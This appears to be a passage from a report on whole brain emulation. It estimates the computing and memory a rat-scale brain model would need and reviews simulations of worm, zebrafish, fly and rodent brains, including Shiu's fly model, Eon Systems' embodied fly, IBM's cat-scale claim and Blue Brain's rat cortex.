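A rat-sized model would need about 33 petaFLOP/s, 98% of it for synapses. At 16 bytes per synapse, it would also need 6.4 terabytes of memory. The neurons' own variables would add little to the memory needed.

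| | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 200 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 140 billion | 400 billion | 170 trillion |
| Simple model, petaFLOP/s | 0.004 | 0.012 | 5 |
| Simple model, memory | 1.1 TB | 3.2 TB | 1,400 TB |
| Detailed model, petaFLOP/s | 11 | 33 | 14,000 |
| Detailed model, memory | 2.2 TB | 6.4 TB | 2,700 TB |

The detailed model's figure for a human brain, 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 160 million FLOP/s per neuron, matches the one that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* takes from the data behind the 2025 report. Yet a figure caption by Zanichelli and colleagues gives only about 0.1 petaFLOP/s for a mouse brain, or 1.4 million FLOP/s per neuron. A neuron modelled with the same equations and number of synapses should need the same computing power in either species.

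The caption probably leaves out the work of updating every synapse at every step. Its range of 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron includes the 3.45 million that a five-compartment neuron needs without synapses. A program that updated synapses only when spikes arrived would also need close to that range. The caption's memory figure, 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, seems to include synapses, since 2,000 of them at 8 to 16 bytes each would take up 16 to 32 kilobytes. On the project's website, Zanichelli and colleagues give 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for a mouse, which agrees much better with the human figure and is therefore safer to scale up to a rat.

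### Memory and communication

Before a chip can update a synapse, it has to fetch the synapse's state from memory. The H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia that AI companies use in large numbers, can do 67 trillion ordinary operations per second. It has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can read only about 3 trillion bytes per second from it. The detailed rat model would have to read:

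400 billion × 16 bytes × 10,000 = 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bytes per second

About 80 H100s could hold this model and about 490 could do the arithmetic, but fetching the data in time would take about 21,000. A better data layout might cut the traffic tenfold, but fetching would still need about four times as many chips as the arithmetic.

Faster processors alone won't solve this. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory speed and 1.4-fold for the speed of links between chips. At those rates, processing speed grows about 243-fold in ten years, while memory speed grows about 10-fold and link speed about 5-fold.

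The links matter because many spikes have to reach neurons on other chips, and every chip must wait for the latest spikes before it moves on. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, explain that this communication quickly comes to need more resources than simulating the neurons. A 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on some 14,000 GPUs ran at least 65 times slower than real time, which Schons attributes mainly to communication.

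Simplifying the neurons wouldn't remove the hardware bottlenecks. Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020), in *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, analysed three published models, two with point neurons and one with detailed neurons, and predicted that memory speed and network delays would become severe bottlenecks for all three as they grew. The type of synapse affected the load on memory more than the shape of the neurons did. Their analysis left out learning, which would add to the data each synapse has to store.

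The speed of a rat simulation matters because modellers would need to test whether the simulated rat learns. At a hundredth of real-time speed, simulating one month of a rat's life would take more than eight years.

### Computing only when a spike arrives

Most synapses do nothing in most time steps. At three spikes a second and 10,000 steps a second, a synapse receives a spike in only 0.03% of them. Event-driven software leaves it alone until the next spike, then uses a formula to work out how far it has recovered in the meantime. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts this at about 100 operations per spike, or 300 per second at this firing rate, compared with 80,000 for updating at every step. For the detailed rat model, the total becomes:

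400 billion × 300 + 6.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

This is about 0.8 petaFLOP/s, a fortieth of the earlier figure. The simulation must still solve the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for each neuron at every step, which limits the reduction and now accounts for most of the arithmetic. Memory traffic falls about 800-fold, but the remaining reads are scattered. Chips handle scattered reads at only 10 to 30% of their top speed, so fetching the data would still take roughly 85 to 260 H100s.

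The savings will be harder to get in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain-modelling software for GPUs lacks event-driven operations, and that managing the events can cancel out the benefit when many neurons fire at once. Neuromorphic chips, designed for event-driven computation, are an alternative. Intel's Hala Point system has room for 1.15 billion neurons, more than five times as many as a rat has, but only 128 billion synapses, about a third of the number assumed here.

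### From a human's chips to a rat's

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation running in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. The estimate comes from a rough appendix written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It starts from the detailed model above and doubles the memory per synapse to allow for long-term learning. It then assumes that the software is event-driven and that many of the numbers are stored in 16 bits instead of 32. With those savings, the number of chips depends on the memory needed to hold the synapses, about 3.5 petabytes.

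The highest estimate, 40,000 chips, is for a model that keeps every synapse. The lower estimates assume that modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses (the appendix suggests 50 to 90%), but nobody has shown that this is safe in a realistic brain model. Deleting synapses also fits poorly with a definition of emulation that requires an accurate connectome, so 40,000 is the better figure to use. Even that may be too low, because the appendix assumes that each neuron spikes once per second. At three spikes per second, fetching the data could require more chips than storing it.

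A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the initial size of xAI's Colossus, would supply about half the computing power that the detailed human model needs, although Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that such a cluster could run a human model even without event-driven software. The cluster's theoretical peak of 100 exaFLOP/s depends on circuits for multiplying dense tables of numbers, and brain models are too sparse and irregular to use them. Without those circuits, each chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, which gives the cluster 6.7 exaFLOP/s.

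Matching a brain's abilities may take far less computing power than emulating the brain. In a 2020 report on the website of the funder Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 1 petaFLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. The detailed rat model needs 33 times as much computing power unless it uses event-driven software.

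A rat has about 1/425 as many synapses as a human, so if simulating a human brain takes 40,000 chips, simulating a rat brain would take about 94. The higher firing rate makes 100 to 260 chips more realistic, or up to about 650 if a rat has a trillion synapses. At $2 per chip-hour, running 250 chips continuously for a year would cost about $4.4 million, roughly the price of one 61-beam microscope. Computing power is therefore not a serious obstacle to running a rat-sized model in 2026 at either of these levels of detail, although someone would have to write much of the software.

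A rat model could need more computing power than today's supercomputers have if it had to include more biological detail. Scaling Sandberg and Bostrom's human figures to 0.26% gives 26 exaFLOP/s for their level 5, which divides the brain into about as many compartments as it has synapses. That is 15 times the 1.74 exaFLOP/s that the US supercomputer El Capitan reaches. Level 6, which adds the chemistry inside each compartment, would need 15,000 El Capitans. Both levels fall within the range their workshop favoured, so nobody can yet rule out needing that much computing power.

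Fitting the model to recordings could also take much more computing than running it. Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate the amount because it depends heavily on the model, the data and the method. Nobody knows whether trying a million combinations of settings would be enough, but running each for one simulated minute would take a 250-chip cluster almost two years and cost about $8 million.

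## Working models of worm, fish and fly brains

Researchers have finished wiring maps of the worm and the fruit fly, and a single graphics chip can now run a model of an insect's whole nervous system. Neither scanning nor computing power limits models of these animals, so these models are the best test so far of the second premise of the rat route, that a model built from a brain's map would behave like the animal.

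### The worm

The 1986 wiring map of *C. elegans* records about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles. A worm uses its roughly 300 neurons to crawl, search for food, sleep, and learn to avoid smells it associates with harm, but no model yet reproduces all of these behaviors.

The main reason is that nobody has measured how most of the neurons respond to their inputs. Most worm neurons probably signal through graded changes in voltage rather than spikes, so a model needs accurate values for each cell's electrical properties. For decades researchers could measure these only with glass pipettes, and a 2025 essay in Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University instead used machine learning to choose values that made a simulated worm react to a poke on the head as a real one does, but the simulated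 worm did little else. This is another example of parameter degeneracy, since values that reproduce one behaviour may not match the real worm's.

The wiring map also misses some signals, including those carried by the worm's more than 300 neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. That is about a quarter of the 89,700 possible pairs of sender and receiver in a 300-neuron animal. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some travelled outside synapses. None of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

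OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the whole animal, from its ion channels to its crawling body. One program simulated the neurons, using models that ranged from integrate-and-fire to multi-compartment cells, and another simulated the muscles and the surrounding fluid. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team borrowed values from other species. The simulated worm managed basic crawling, but it could not react to what it touched because signals passed from the neurons to the body and not back. In the Asterisk essay, a researcher who works on worm simulation says that OpenWorm has made little progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation in the past ten years, for lack of data.

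A parallel project, Nemaload, set out to collect the missing data from living worms. Its founder, David Dalrymple, wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012, before the tools for recording from whole worms were ready.

BAAIWorm (2024) is a big improvement on OpenWorm because its simulated brain and body affect each other. It models 136 neurons, each split into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The body has 96 muscles and moves through simplified water. The simulated worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it much as a real worm does. When the team deleted the synapses and gap junctions, or the branches of the neurons, the worm moved forward less well.

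BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one of its behaviours. The team checked its cell models against electrical recordings from only five neurons and assigned settings to the others by grouping them with cells of similar function. It then used an optimisation program to set the synapse strengths so that the network's activity matched calcium recordings. BAAIWorm may therefore match the worm's activity through mechanisms that the worm doesn't use, and reproducing one behaviour isn't enough to rule that out.

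A group of neuroscientists proposed in 2023 to measure the effect of every neuron in a worm on every other. Researchers would activate one neuron at a time with light, record the rest, and repeat this across many worms and conditions until they knew how each cell turns inputs into outputs. Some of the tools exist. One strain of worm has a light-activated switch and a calcium indicator in all its neurons, and another has colour-coded neurons so that researchers can identify each cell. The group expects the experiments to take thousands of hours, but it had published no detailed budget by September 2025.

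This plan deserves funding before any attempt to emulate a rat, because it would show whether complete data are enough to emulate even one animal, at a tiny fraction of the cost of scanning a rat. Success would still leave doubts about mammals, because rat neurons mostly spike, unlike most of the worm's, and the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses.

### The zebrafish larva

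A young zebrafish is transparent, so researchers can use microscopes to record activity in most of its brain. By 2013 they had recorded about 80,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons at once, with one measurement per second. That is about 100 times too slow for the fastest cells. Voltage imaging has since reached more than 200 measurements per second across 25,000 to 33,000 neurons, though only in a single fish.

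ZAPBench, released in 2025, is a public test for models, built from one such recording. Researchers fixed a fish's head in place, left its tail free and recorded more than 70,000 neurons for two hours while the fish responded to moving stripes, drifting dots, flashes of light and other images. They detected its attempts to swim from signals in its motor nerves and moved the images to match. Models are given a stretch of past activity and must predict the activity that follows. The benchmark keeps one of the nine conditions out of the training data to test whether models can predict activity in a new situation.

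The best-known entry is a neural network that works on the raw video of the brain. Given only a short stretch of past activity, it predicted better than models that follow each neuron separately, and with a longer stretch it did about as well. In the unfamiliar condition, it predicted the next frame better than later ones. Training it first on recordings from two other fish did not improve its predictions, which is discouraging for plans to combine partial recordings from many rats. But this is a single result on a new benchmark, and the network does not model the fish's wiring, senses or body. Researchers are also mapping the connectome of the same fish, so modellers will be able to test whether knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

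A small part of the fish's brain already provides such a test. To hold its gaze on something, a fish has to convert a brief command to move its eyes into a steady signal that keeps them there. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem, including the circuit that does this, with some 75,000 synapses between them. They built a simple model in which the strength of each connection is its share of the synapses onto the receiving neuron:

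strength from j to i = synapses from j to i ÷ all synapses onto i

The researchers used earlier studies to determine which groups of neurons excite and which inhibit. The model then correctly predicted how strongly the neurons in each group respond to eye position, as measured in recordings from 20 other fish. One animal's wiring was therefore enough to predict activity typical of the species, which is the kind of emulation the second premise requires. But the model matched the spread of responses in each group, not the activity of particular cells, and the circuit contains only about 3% of the fish's neurons.

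Another team's model, simZFish, swims against a current to hold its position, as real larvae do. It has a seven-segment body and two cameras for eyes, and a robot version held its position in moving water using vision alone. The team built the controller from recordings and behaviour, using one unit to represent each population of similar neurons. A model can therefore reproduce a fish's behaviour convincingly without copying its wiring, so realistic behaviour alone is weak evidence that a model is an emulation.

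### Shiu's model of the fly brain

Most recent models of the whole fly brain build on the work of Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They started with all 127,400 neurons that proofreaders had finished in the FlyWire map at the time and represented each one by the same integrate-and-fire equations. Software had already predicted from the images which transmitter each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's output sites appeared to use GABA or glutamate, the team treated the neuron as inhibitory, and otherwise as excitatory. The strength of each connection was:

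strength = +1 or −1 × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The team fitted only the 0.275 and took every other setting from earlier fly studies. They chose that value so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. A resting cell in the model sits 7 millivolts below its threshold and each input fades within milliseconds, so by the model's equations about 160 excitatory synapses have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make the cell fire.

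The team then switched on sensory neurons and watched which other cells responded. Sugar input at 200 spikes per second activated 455 neurons. They also silenced the most active cells one at a time to see which ones MN9 depended on, and compared the results with experiments on living flies. When they shuffled the connection strengths, sugar input activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations.

The model's most impressive predictions were not obvious from the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. It also correctly predicted that a type of taste neuron that biologists had linked to attraction would suppress feeding.

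The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test. In most of the tests, the team checked whether a particular neuron responds to a taste, can trigger a movement or is needed for it. In the largest set, the team used light to activate 106 cell types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend and the other 95 would not. Ten of the 11 did, as did four of the 95, so the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so always guessing "no" would have been right for 87% of them. The model was right on 84% of the predictions outside this experiment.

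These scores cover only two circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae, in one-second runs. They don't mean that the model reproduces 91% of a fly's behaviour or brain activity. Shiu and colleagues warn that even the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

The model has no resting activity, which explains some of its mistakes. In real flies, a neuron called Phantom triggers extension of the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a second neuron that otherwise inhibits a third, which drives feeding. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing. The model also leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger, and it can't learn because its connections never change. All its neurons share the same settings except for whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, but even a "minimal brain emulation" requires more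 varied cell types.

Correct signs mattered more than the exact strength. When the team raised or lowered the fitted strength by 30%, accuracy fell only to 88% or 85%. When they treated glutamate as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false-alarm rate in the experiment on 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%.

### Training a model to see motion

In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues instead built a trainable network based on the wiring of the fly's visual system. They had detailed maps of only part of the system, but it consists of hundreds of similar columns, so they repeated the mapped pattern across 721 columns to get about 45,000 neurons. They kept the number of synapses fixed, along with whether each connection excites or inhibits. Training adjusted a scaling factor for each kind of connection and the properties that all cells of one type share, such as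 how quickly they respond.

The team trained the network to judge the direction and speed of movement in clips from an animated film. They never trained it on recordings from neurons, yet many of its cells behaved like their real counterparts. Some responded only to light edges and others only to dark ones, and the cell types known to detect motion preferred particular directions. The results depended heavily on correct wiring and on correctly specifying whether each connection excites or inhibits.

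A rat modeller who couldn't record from most neurons might try to fill in the missing settings the same way, but the method needs a clear task for the network to learn. Detecting motion is an obvious task for a visual system, but nobody could write down an equivalent for most of a rat's brain. The method also assumes that cells of the same type behave alike.

### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026 the American start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasts the project with earlier ones that relied on machine learning "instead of actual brain data". Barrientos's *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body* makes the stronger claim that the fly walks and grooms without AI training.

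Eon Systems' own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), contradicts this. It reports that the team, which includes Philip Shiu, joined his brain model to Lappalainen's visual model and NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body. The brain model affects the body through a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and through motor neurons for feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these signals into movement. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds.

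| Part of the behaviour | What the brain model supplies | What the team added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forward | Activity of one type of descending neuron | The stepping of the legs, from a trained controller |
| Steering | Activity of two types of descending neuron | A hand-chosen conversion from firing rate to turning |
| Cleaning the antennae | Descending neurons that respond to touch | Virtual dust, and the movements of the front legs |
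| Feeding | MN9's response to sugar | The movement of the proboscis |
| Vision | Activity passed on from the visual model | Almost no link to behaviour yet |
| Escape | Neurons that respond to approaching objects | Not yet connected to the body |

The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, grooms or eats, and the controllers determine how it moves its legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It describes the visual input as "decorative" and says the simulated fly doesn't prove that structure alone can produce all of a real fly's behaviour.

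No accuracy figure applies to the embodied fly, and Eon's account gives no score for how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real one's. The announcement text in Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload* gives 95% as the accuracy of the earlier model, which had no body. That number matches the result for the 106 cell types. Shiu's 91% comes from the same bodiless model.

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long argued for preserving brains in the hope of later uploading them, publicly called the video misleading. In a real upload, he wrote, more than 100,000 neurons would show the same activity as in a living fly performing the same action. Neuroscientists can't build that yet because they don't know how each type of neuron and synapse behaves. His standard is close to the definition of emulation used here. Eon's fly clearly doesn't meet that definition, so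 it is a simulation.

A trained controller can make almost any brain model appear to work. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that uses the fly's connectome as its architecture. Other researchers linked a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly. To find out what the wiring contributes, researchers need to connect brain and body without training, or repeat the experiment with the wiring shuffled.

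### Models with a nerve cord

Shiu's model covers only the brain, but the newest fly maps include the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran both the male map and a female one of similar size, using Shiu's neuron equations and simulated bodies. The wiring alone produced several reflexes. Sugar made the proboscis extend, and pushing a leg joint made the leg's motor neurons oppose the push. In the male model, a growing dark disc triggered the neurons for an escape take-off on the correct side, but the female model never signalled take-off.

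Neither model could stand, walk on six legs or fly stably. With only the connectome in control, the body sagged to about 0.8 millimetres off the ground, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 millimetres when standing. Muñoz Arias had to add a ready-made walking controller and a trained flight controller, which the connectome could then steer. Sugar under the feet makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it never had this effect in either model.

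The choice of neuron model also changed the result. With spiking neurons, the leg circuits produced a rhythm in at most 5% of 4,320 runs. When Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with simpler units that represent only firing rates, and gave them a smooth command, most of the male model's leg circuits oscillated. Adding biological detail in one respect does not guarantee better behaviour when other details are missing.

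Rhythm alone turns out to be easy to get. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits from the male map and from an earlier map of another male's nerve cord. They compared each with 30 rewired versions that kept more and more of the original's general structure. For one map, 9 of the 30 rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real one, and for the other, 14 were. Walking also requires opposing muscles to take turns, so the team measured the correlation ρ between the activity of the motor neurons that straighten a joint and those that bend it:

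S = average of −ρ over 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups

Perfect alternation would give S = 1, and pairs that were barely active counted as zero. The male map scored 0.31 and its best rewired version scored 0.14. For the earlier map, the corresponding scores were 0.17 and 0.08. In both maps, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit its opponent through an intermediate cell, and none of the rewired networks had this pattern. When Guan and colleagues swapped inputs between opposing groups, the alternation disappeared. The wiring clearly provides part of what a fly needs to walk, but a model that has no body and scores 0.31 is still far from reproducing walking.

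Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put the female map in a body without fitting any of its settings and tested whether the fly could find food by smell. It reached 95% of 32 odour sources hidden behind walls, while a version with shuffled wiring reached 18%. However, a hand-written rule turned the fly towards or away from the stronger smell. The network supplied this rule with a single number, which set how attractive the smell was.

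Muñoz Arias rebuilt this system and reached 71% of the sources, so the copy was imperfect. With the rule switched off, the fly did no better than a random walk. With the attractiveness fixed at +1, the shuffled network found food about as well as the real one (22.9 sources against 23.5). In this model, the wiring determines whether a smell is attractive, but not how the fly reaches it. Minnick and colleagues had found something similar, and they acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

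Minnick and colleagues also tried to make their fly learn, which none of the other fly models here can do. They added a rule that weakens certain synapses in the fly's smell-learning centre when a punishment signal arrives. After training, the fly turned away from an odour it had approached before. But it learned to avoid the odour even when the punishment came without the odour. In the model, 68% of the cells that encode smells responded to any given odour, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, and most of them kept firing when there was no odour. The team had to reduce the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value before the fly learned only when odour and punishment came together.

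### What the flies mean for a rat

No model of any animal yet meets the second premise. Researchers have a map of the fly brain and the computers to run a model of it, but they still don't have a simulated fly that walks without help, so having both is not enough to meet the premise.

Adding missing biology has repaired some of these failures, so they aren't evidence that emulation is impossible. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, and seven passed outright. The main escape neuron failed to activate the motor neuron for jumping until the team added a stand-in for the gap junction that links them in real flies. Two steering neurons turned the fly the wrong way when the rest of the network was silent. With background activity, one turned it correctly from both sides and the other from only one side. If these repairs are typical, a model with enough measured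 detail might eventually behave like the animal it was copied from.

The repairs relied on knowledge that rat modellers mostly lack. Fly researchers can identify individual neurons and know what many of them do, so they can tell when a pathway is wrong and often why. They also knew what share of the smell cells should respond to an odour. Rat modellers would have to get about 1,200 times as many neurons right without most of this knowledge.

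A scan of a rat's brain would also leave out its spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for its legs. The modellers would have to map the cord or replace it with a trained controller, as Eon did. With a controller, they would need to repeat their tests with shuffled wiring to check whether the simulated rat's behaviour came from its brain.

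## Simulations of rodent brains so far

Fly modellers start from a finished wiring map. Nobody has one for a rodent brain, so modellers of mice and rats have had to connect their neurons at random or by rules based on averages. Some of their models are enormous, and news reports have called them mouse, rat or cat brains. But a model's size is weak evidence for the second premise of the rat route, that a model would behave like the animal. It matters much more where the wiring came from and how closely the model was compared with a living brain.

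### IBM's mouse-scale and rat-scale runs

In December 2006 a team at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha, simulated 8 million neurons on a Blue Gene/L supercomputer with 4,096 processors. Modha (2007) reported that each neuron had 6,300 synapses and that one second of model time took ten seconds to compute. The team counted this as half a mouse's cortex, assuming a whole cortex has 16 million neurons. Current estimates are closer to 10 million.

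Within months the team had reached 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses on 32,768 processors, and called the model rat-scale. That is probably more neurons than a rat's cortex has, since a rat has only a little over 60 million outside its cerebellum. The program modeled cells as point neurons and updated them every millisecond. Synapses could strengthen or weaken during a run under a rule based on spike timing. At 16 bytes each, the synapses would have filled about 7 of the machine's 8 terabytes of memory.

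*FAQs and Summary* (Modha, 2007) described the speed as near real time. When the model's neurons fired once a second on average, simulating one second took nine seconds, and the time rose in proportion to the firing rate. At the 1.5 to 4 spikes per second that researchers have recorded in rats, it would have taken about 14 to 36 seconds, which was still very fast for a computer of the time.

The mouse-scale and rat-scale models both used random wiring instead of copying an animal's. In the mouse-scale model, the team divided the neurons into 32,768 groups of 500 and connected each group to 100 others chosen at random. Each neuron made 80 synapses in each of those 100 groups, or 8,000 in total. The team took only a few averages from biology, such as the number of synapses per neuron and the four-to-one ratio of excitatory to inhibitory cells.

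"Rat-scale" therefore described the number of neurons and synapses. Modha said the model was not a rat brain and added that "it most certainly does not sniff cheese yet". His summary does not compare the model with recordings from rats, because the team was testing whether a computer could handle a network that large. It could, but running a random network of the right size is no evidence that a model would behave like a rat.

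### The cat-scale claim

In November 2009 the IBM team and a colleague at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced a model whose largest version had 1.6 billion neurons, about twice as many as the team attributed to a cat's cortex, and almost 9 trillion synapses. They ran it on a newer machine with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, reported that the model ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time.

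This model included more biological detail than the rat-scale one. Its time steps were ten times shorter, its simulated synapses included four types of channel found in the cortex, and it added the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to and from the cortex. Much of the wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of the cat's cortex. The team also compared the model's activity with that of real brains. When they showed the model the IBM logo, activity spread between groups of neurons in a pattern that Modha called remarkably similar to the one seen in experiments. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. These are loose tests, since networks with very different wiring can produce waves and slow rhythms.

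Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who led a rival project and had just promised a simulated human brain within ten years, was furious. He wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him calling the announcement a "hoax" and a "PR stunt". His scientific objection was that IBM had used point neurons. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009) summarises his complaints that the cells had no branches or detailed ion channels and that the synapses were "totally trivial".

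Markram was right about the biology, but the charge of fraud was unfair. Modha had said before the announcement that the model could not do what a cat's brain does, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he regularly corrected journalists who left out the word "scale". The team won a Gordon Bell Prize, which is awarded for high-performance computing, not neuroscience. Still, the publicity was likely to confuse people. Berkeley Lab (2009) described the result as progress towards a computer that "simulates and emulates" the brain's abilities for sensation, perception and cognition.

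In a book excerpt published by Scientific American, *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung points out that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain. Markram's neurons were more realistic than Modha's, but neither researcher had a clear criterion for success. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* adds that neither model had senses or movements, and that the activity in both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like the brain activity of a waking cat.

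### Blue Brain's block of rat cortex

Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, initially in partnership with IBM. The project aimed to build a digital mouse brain, but its best-known models are of the rat.

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, published in *Cell* in 2015 by Markram and about 80 colleagues, describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, in a region that processes touch. The model has about 31,000 neurons, 0.02% of a rat's total, and 37 million synapses, but each neuron has a realistic branching shape and hundreds of compartments.

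The team first measured how many neurons of each type the cortex contains, sorting them into 55 types by shape and then by how they fire. It filled a virtual block with copies of neurons it had traced in slices of rat brain. For each type, it adjusted the ion channels until the model cell responded to current as the recorded cells had.

To wire the neurons together, software found every point where one cell's axon passed within a few micrometres of another cell's dendrite. These near-touches greatly outnumber real synapses, so the software had to delete most of them. Connected neurons in the cortex usually share several synapses, while most neighbours share none. To reproduce this, the software removed every near-touch between many pairs of cells and kept several between others, until the averages matched measurements from real tissue.

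This rule is a refinement of Peters' rule, the idea that neurons connect more or less by chance wherever their branches meet. It requires only the shapes and positions of the cells, so modellers can use it to connect types of neuron that nobody has ever recorded together. But it can't recover wiring that depends on anything else, including what the rat has learned, so two littermates raised in different cages would get the same statistical wiring.

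In 2015, Kasthuri and colleagues also reported direct evidence against the simple form of the rule. They traced every branch in a tiny piece of mouse cortex and found that closeness was not enough to predict which cells shared synapses. Some axons made several synapses on one dendrite but none on others that they touched just as often. Before that result, Seung had warned in Scientific American that a simulation with the wrong connectivity will be wrong, however good its neurons are.

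Even so, the 2015 model reproduced some patterns of activity seen in real brain tissue. When the team set the calcium around the cells to the level typical of experiments on brain slices, the neurons fired in synchronised bursts, as they do in slices. At a lower level, closer to a living brain's, the firing became irregular. Some neurons then fired in step with the rest of the network and others fairly independently, as neuroscientists had already seen in living animals. The team had fitted the individual cells and synapses to data but had not adjusted the model to produce these patterns, so they are better evidence than IBM's travelling waves. However, many different circuits might produce the same patterns of group activity.

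### The 2024 model

The project's last large model of the cortex covers eight neighbouring regions of the rat's touch cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It is about 135 times the size of the 2015 block and contains 2% of a rat's neurons. Reimann and colleagues described its anatomy, and Isbister and colleagues described its activity. Besides local synapses, the model has longer connections between regions. The closeness rule can't supply these because slicing cuts off the axons that make them, so the team added them from data on how strongly the regions connect.

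Most of the input to a real piece of cortex comes from elsewhere in the brain. The modellers replaced this with random input to each cell, and adjusted the amount until the neurons in each layer fired at plausible rates. They kept these settings while repeating a series of published experiments on the model.

In one set of simulations, the researchers stimulated the model through its thalamic inputs, as a touch on the whiskers would. The cells responded in roughly the right order, with timing accurate to within milliseconds. In other simulations, the researchers copied optogenetic experiments, silencing one layer of the cortex to see how the layer above responded and activating inhibitory neurons to see how that changed the response to a stimulus. The model broadly reproduced the published results.

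Using one set of settings throughout makes this a harder test than fitting a new model to each experiment. However, several of the original experiments used mice, and the model doesn't include the part of the cortex that handles the whiskers. The model's success could mean that rodent cortex works in much the same way from region to region, or that the comparisons were too coarse to reveal the differences.

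Isbister and colleagues also rewired the model to follow targeting patterns seen in electron microscopy of mouse cortex, where some types of inhibitory neuron tend to connect to particular targets, such as the cell body or other inhibitory neurons. They then compared the rewired model's activity with the original's. This is a sensible way to find out which features of the wiring matter, and it will become more useful as connectomes grow.

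The synapses in these experiments changed over fractions of a second, but the changes did not last, so the model did not learn. In a separate study, Ecker and colleagues added a calcium-driven rule for lasting changes to part of the model and ran it for minutes of simulated time. The network stayed stable and only a small share of its synapses changed. This is encouraging because a faulty learning rule could easily have driven the activity out of control, but nobody knows whether the right synapses changed, and the run was far shorter than the days over which a rat learns.

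### Frégnac's criticism and the end of the project

Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who studies vision, was one of the best-known critics of this kind of research. In a 2017 essay in *Science*, he argued that large projects were putting tools and data collection ahead of scientific questions, and that having a lot of data is not the same as having knowledge. On this view, neuroscientists who built a detailed copy of a piece of cortex without a theory of what the cortex does would not understand the copy any better than the original.

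The modellers defended their work by arguing that building a model forces scientists to combine scattered measurements, and so shows which ones conflict and which are missing. They called the 2015 reconstruction a first draft and stressed that its network activity emerged without tuning. In 2024 they released a large part of the newer model so that others could test it.

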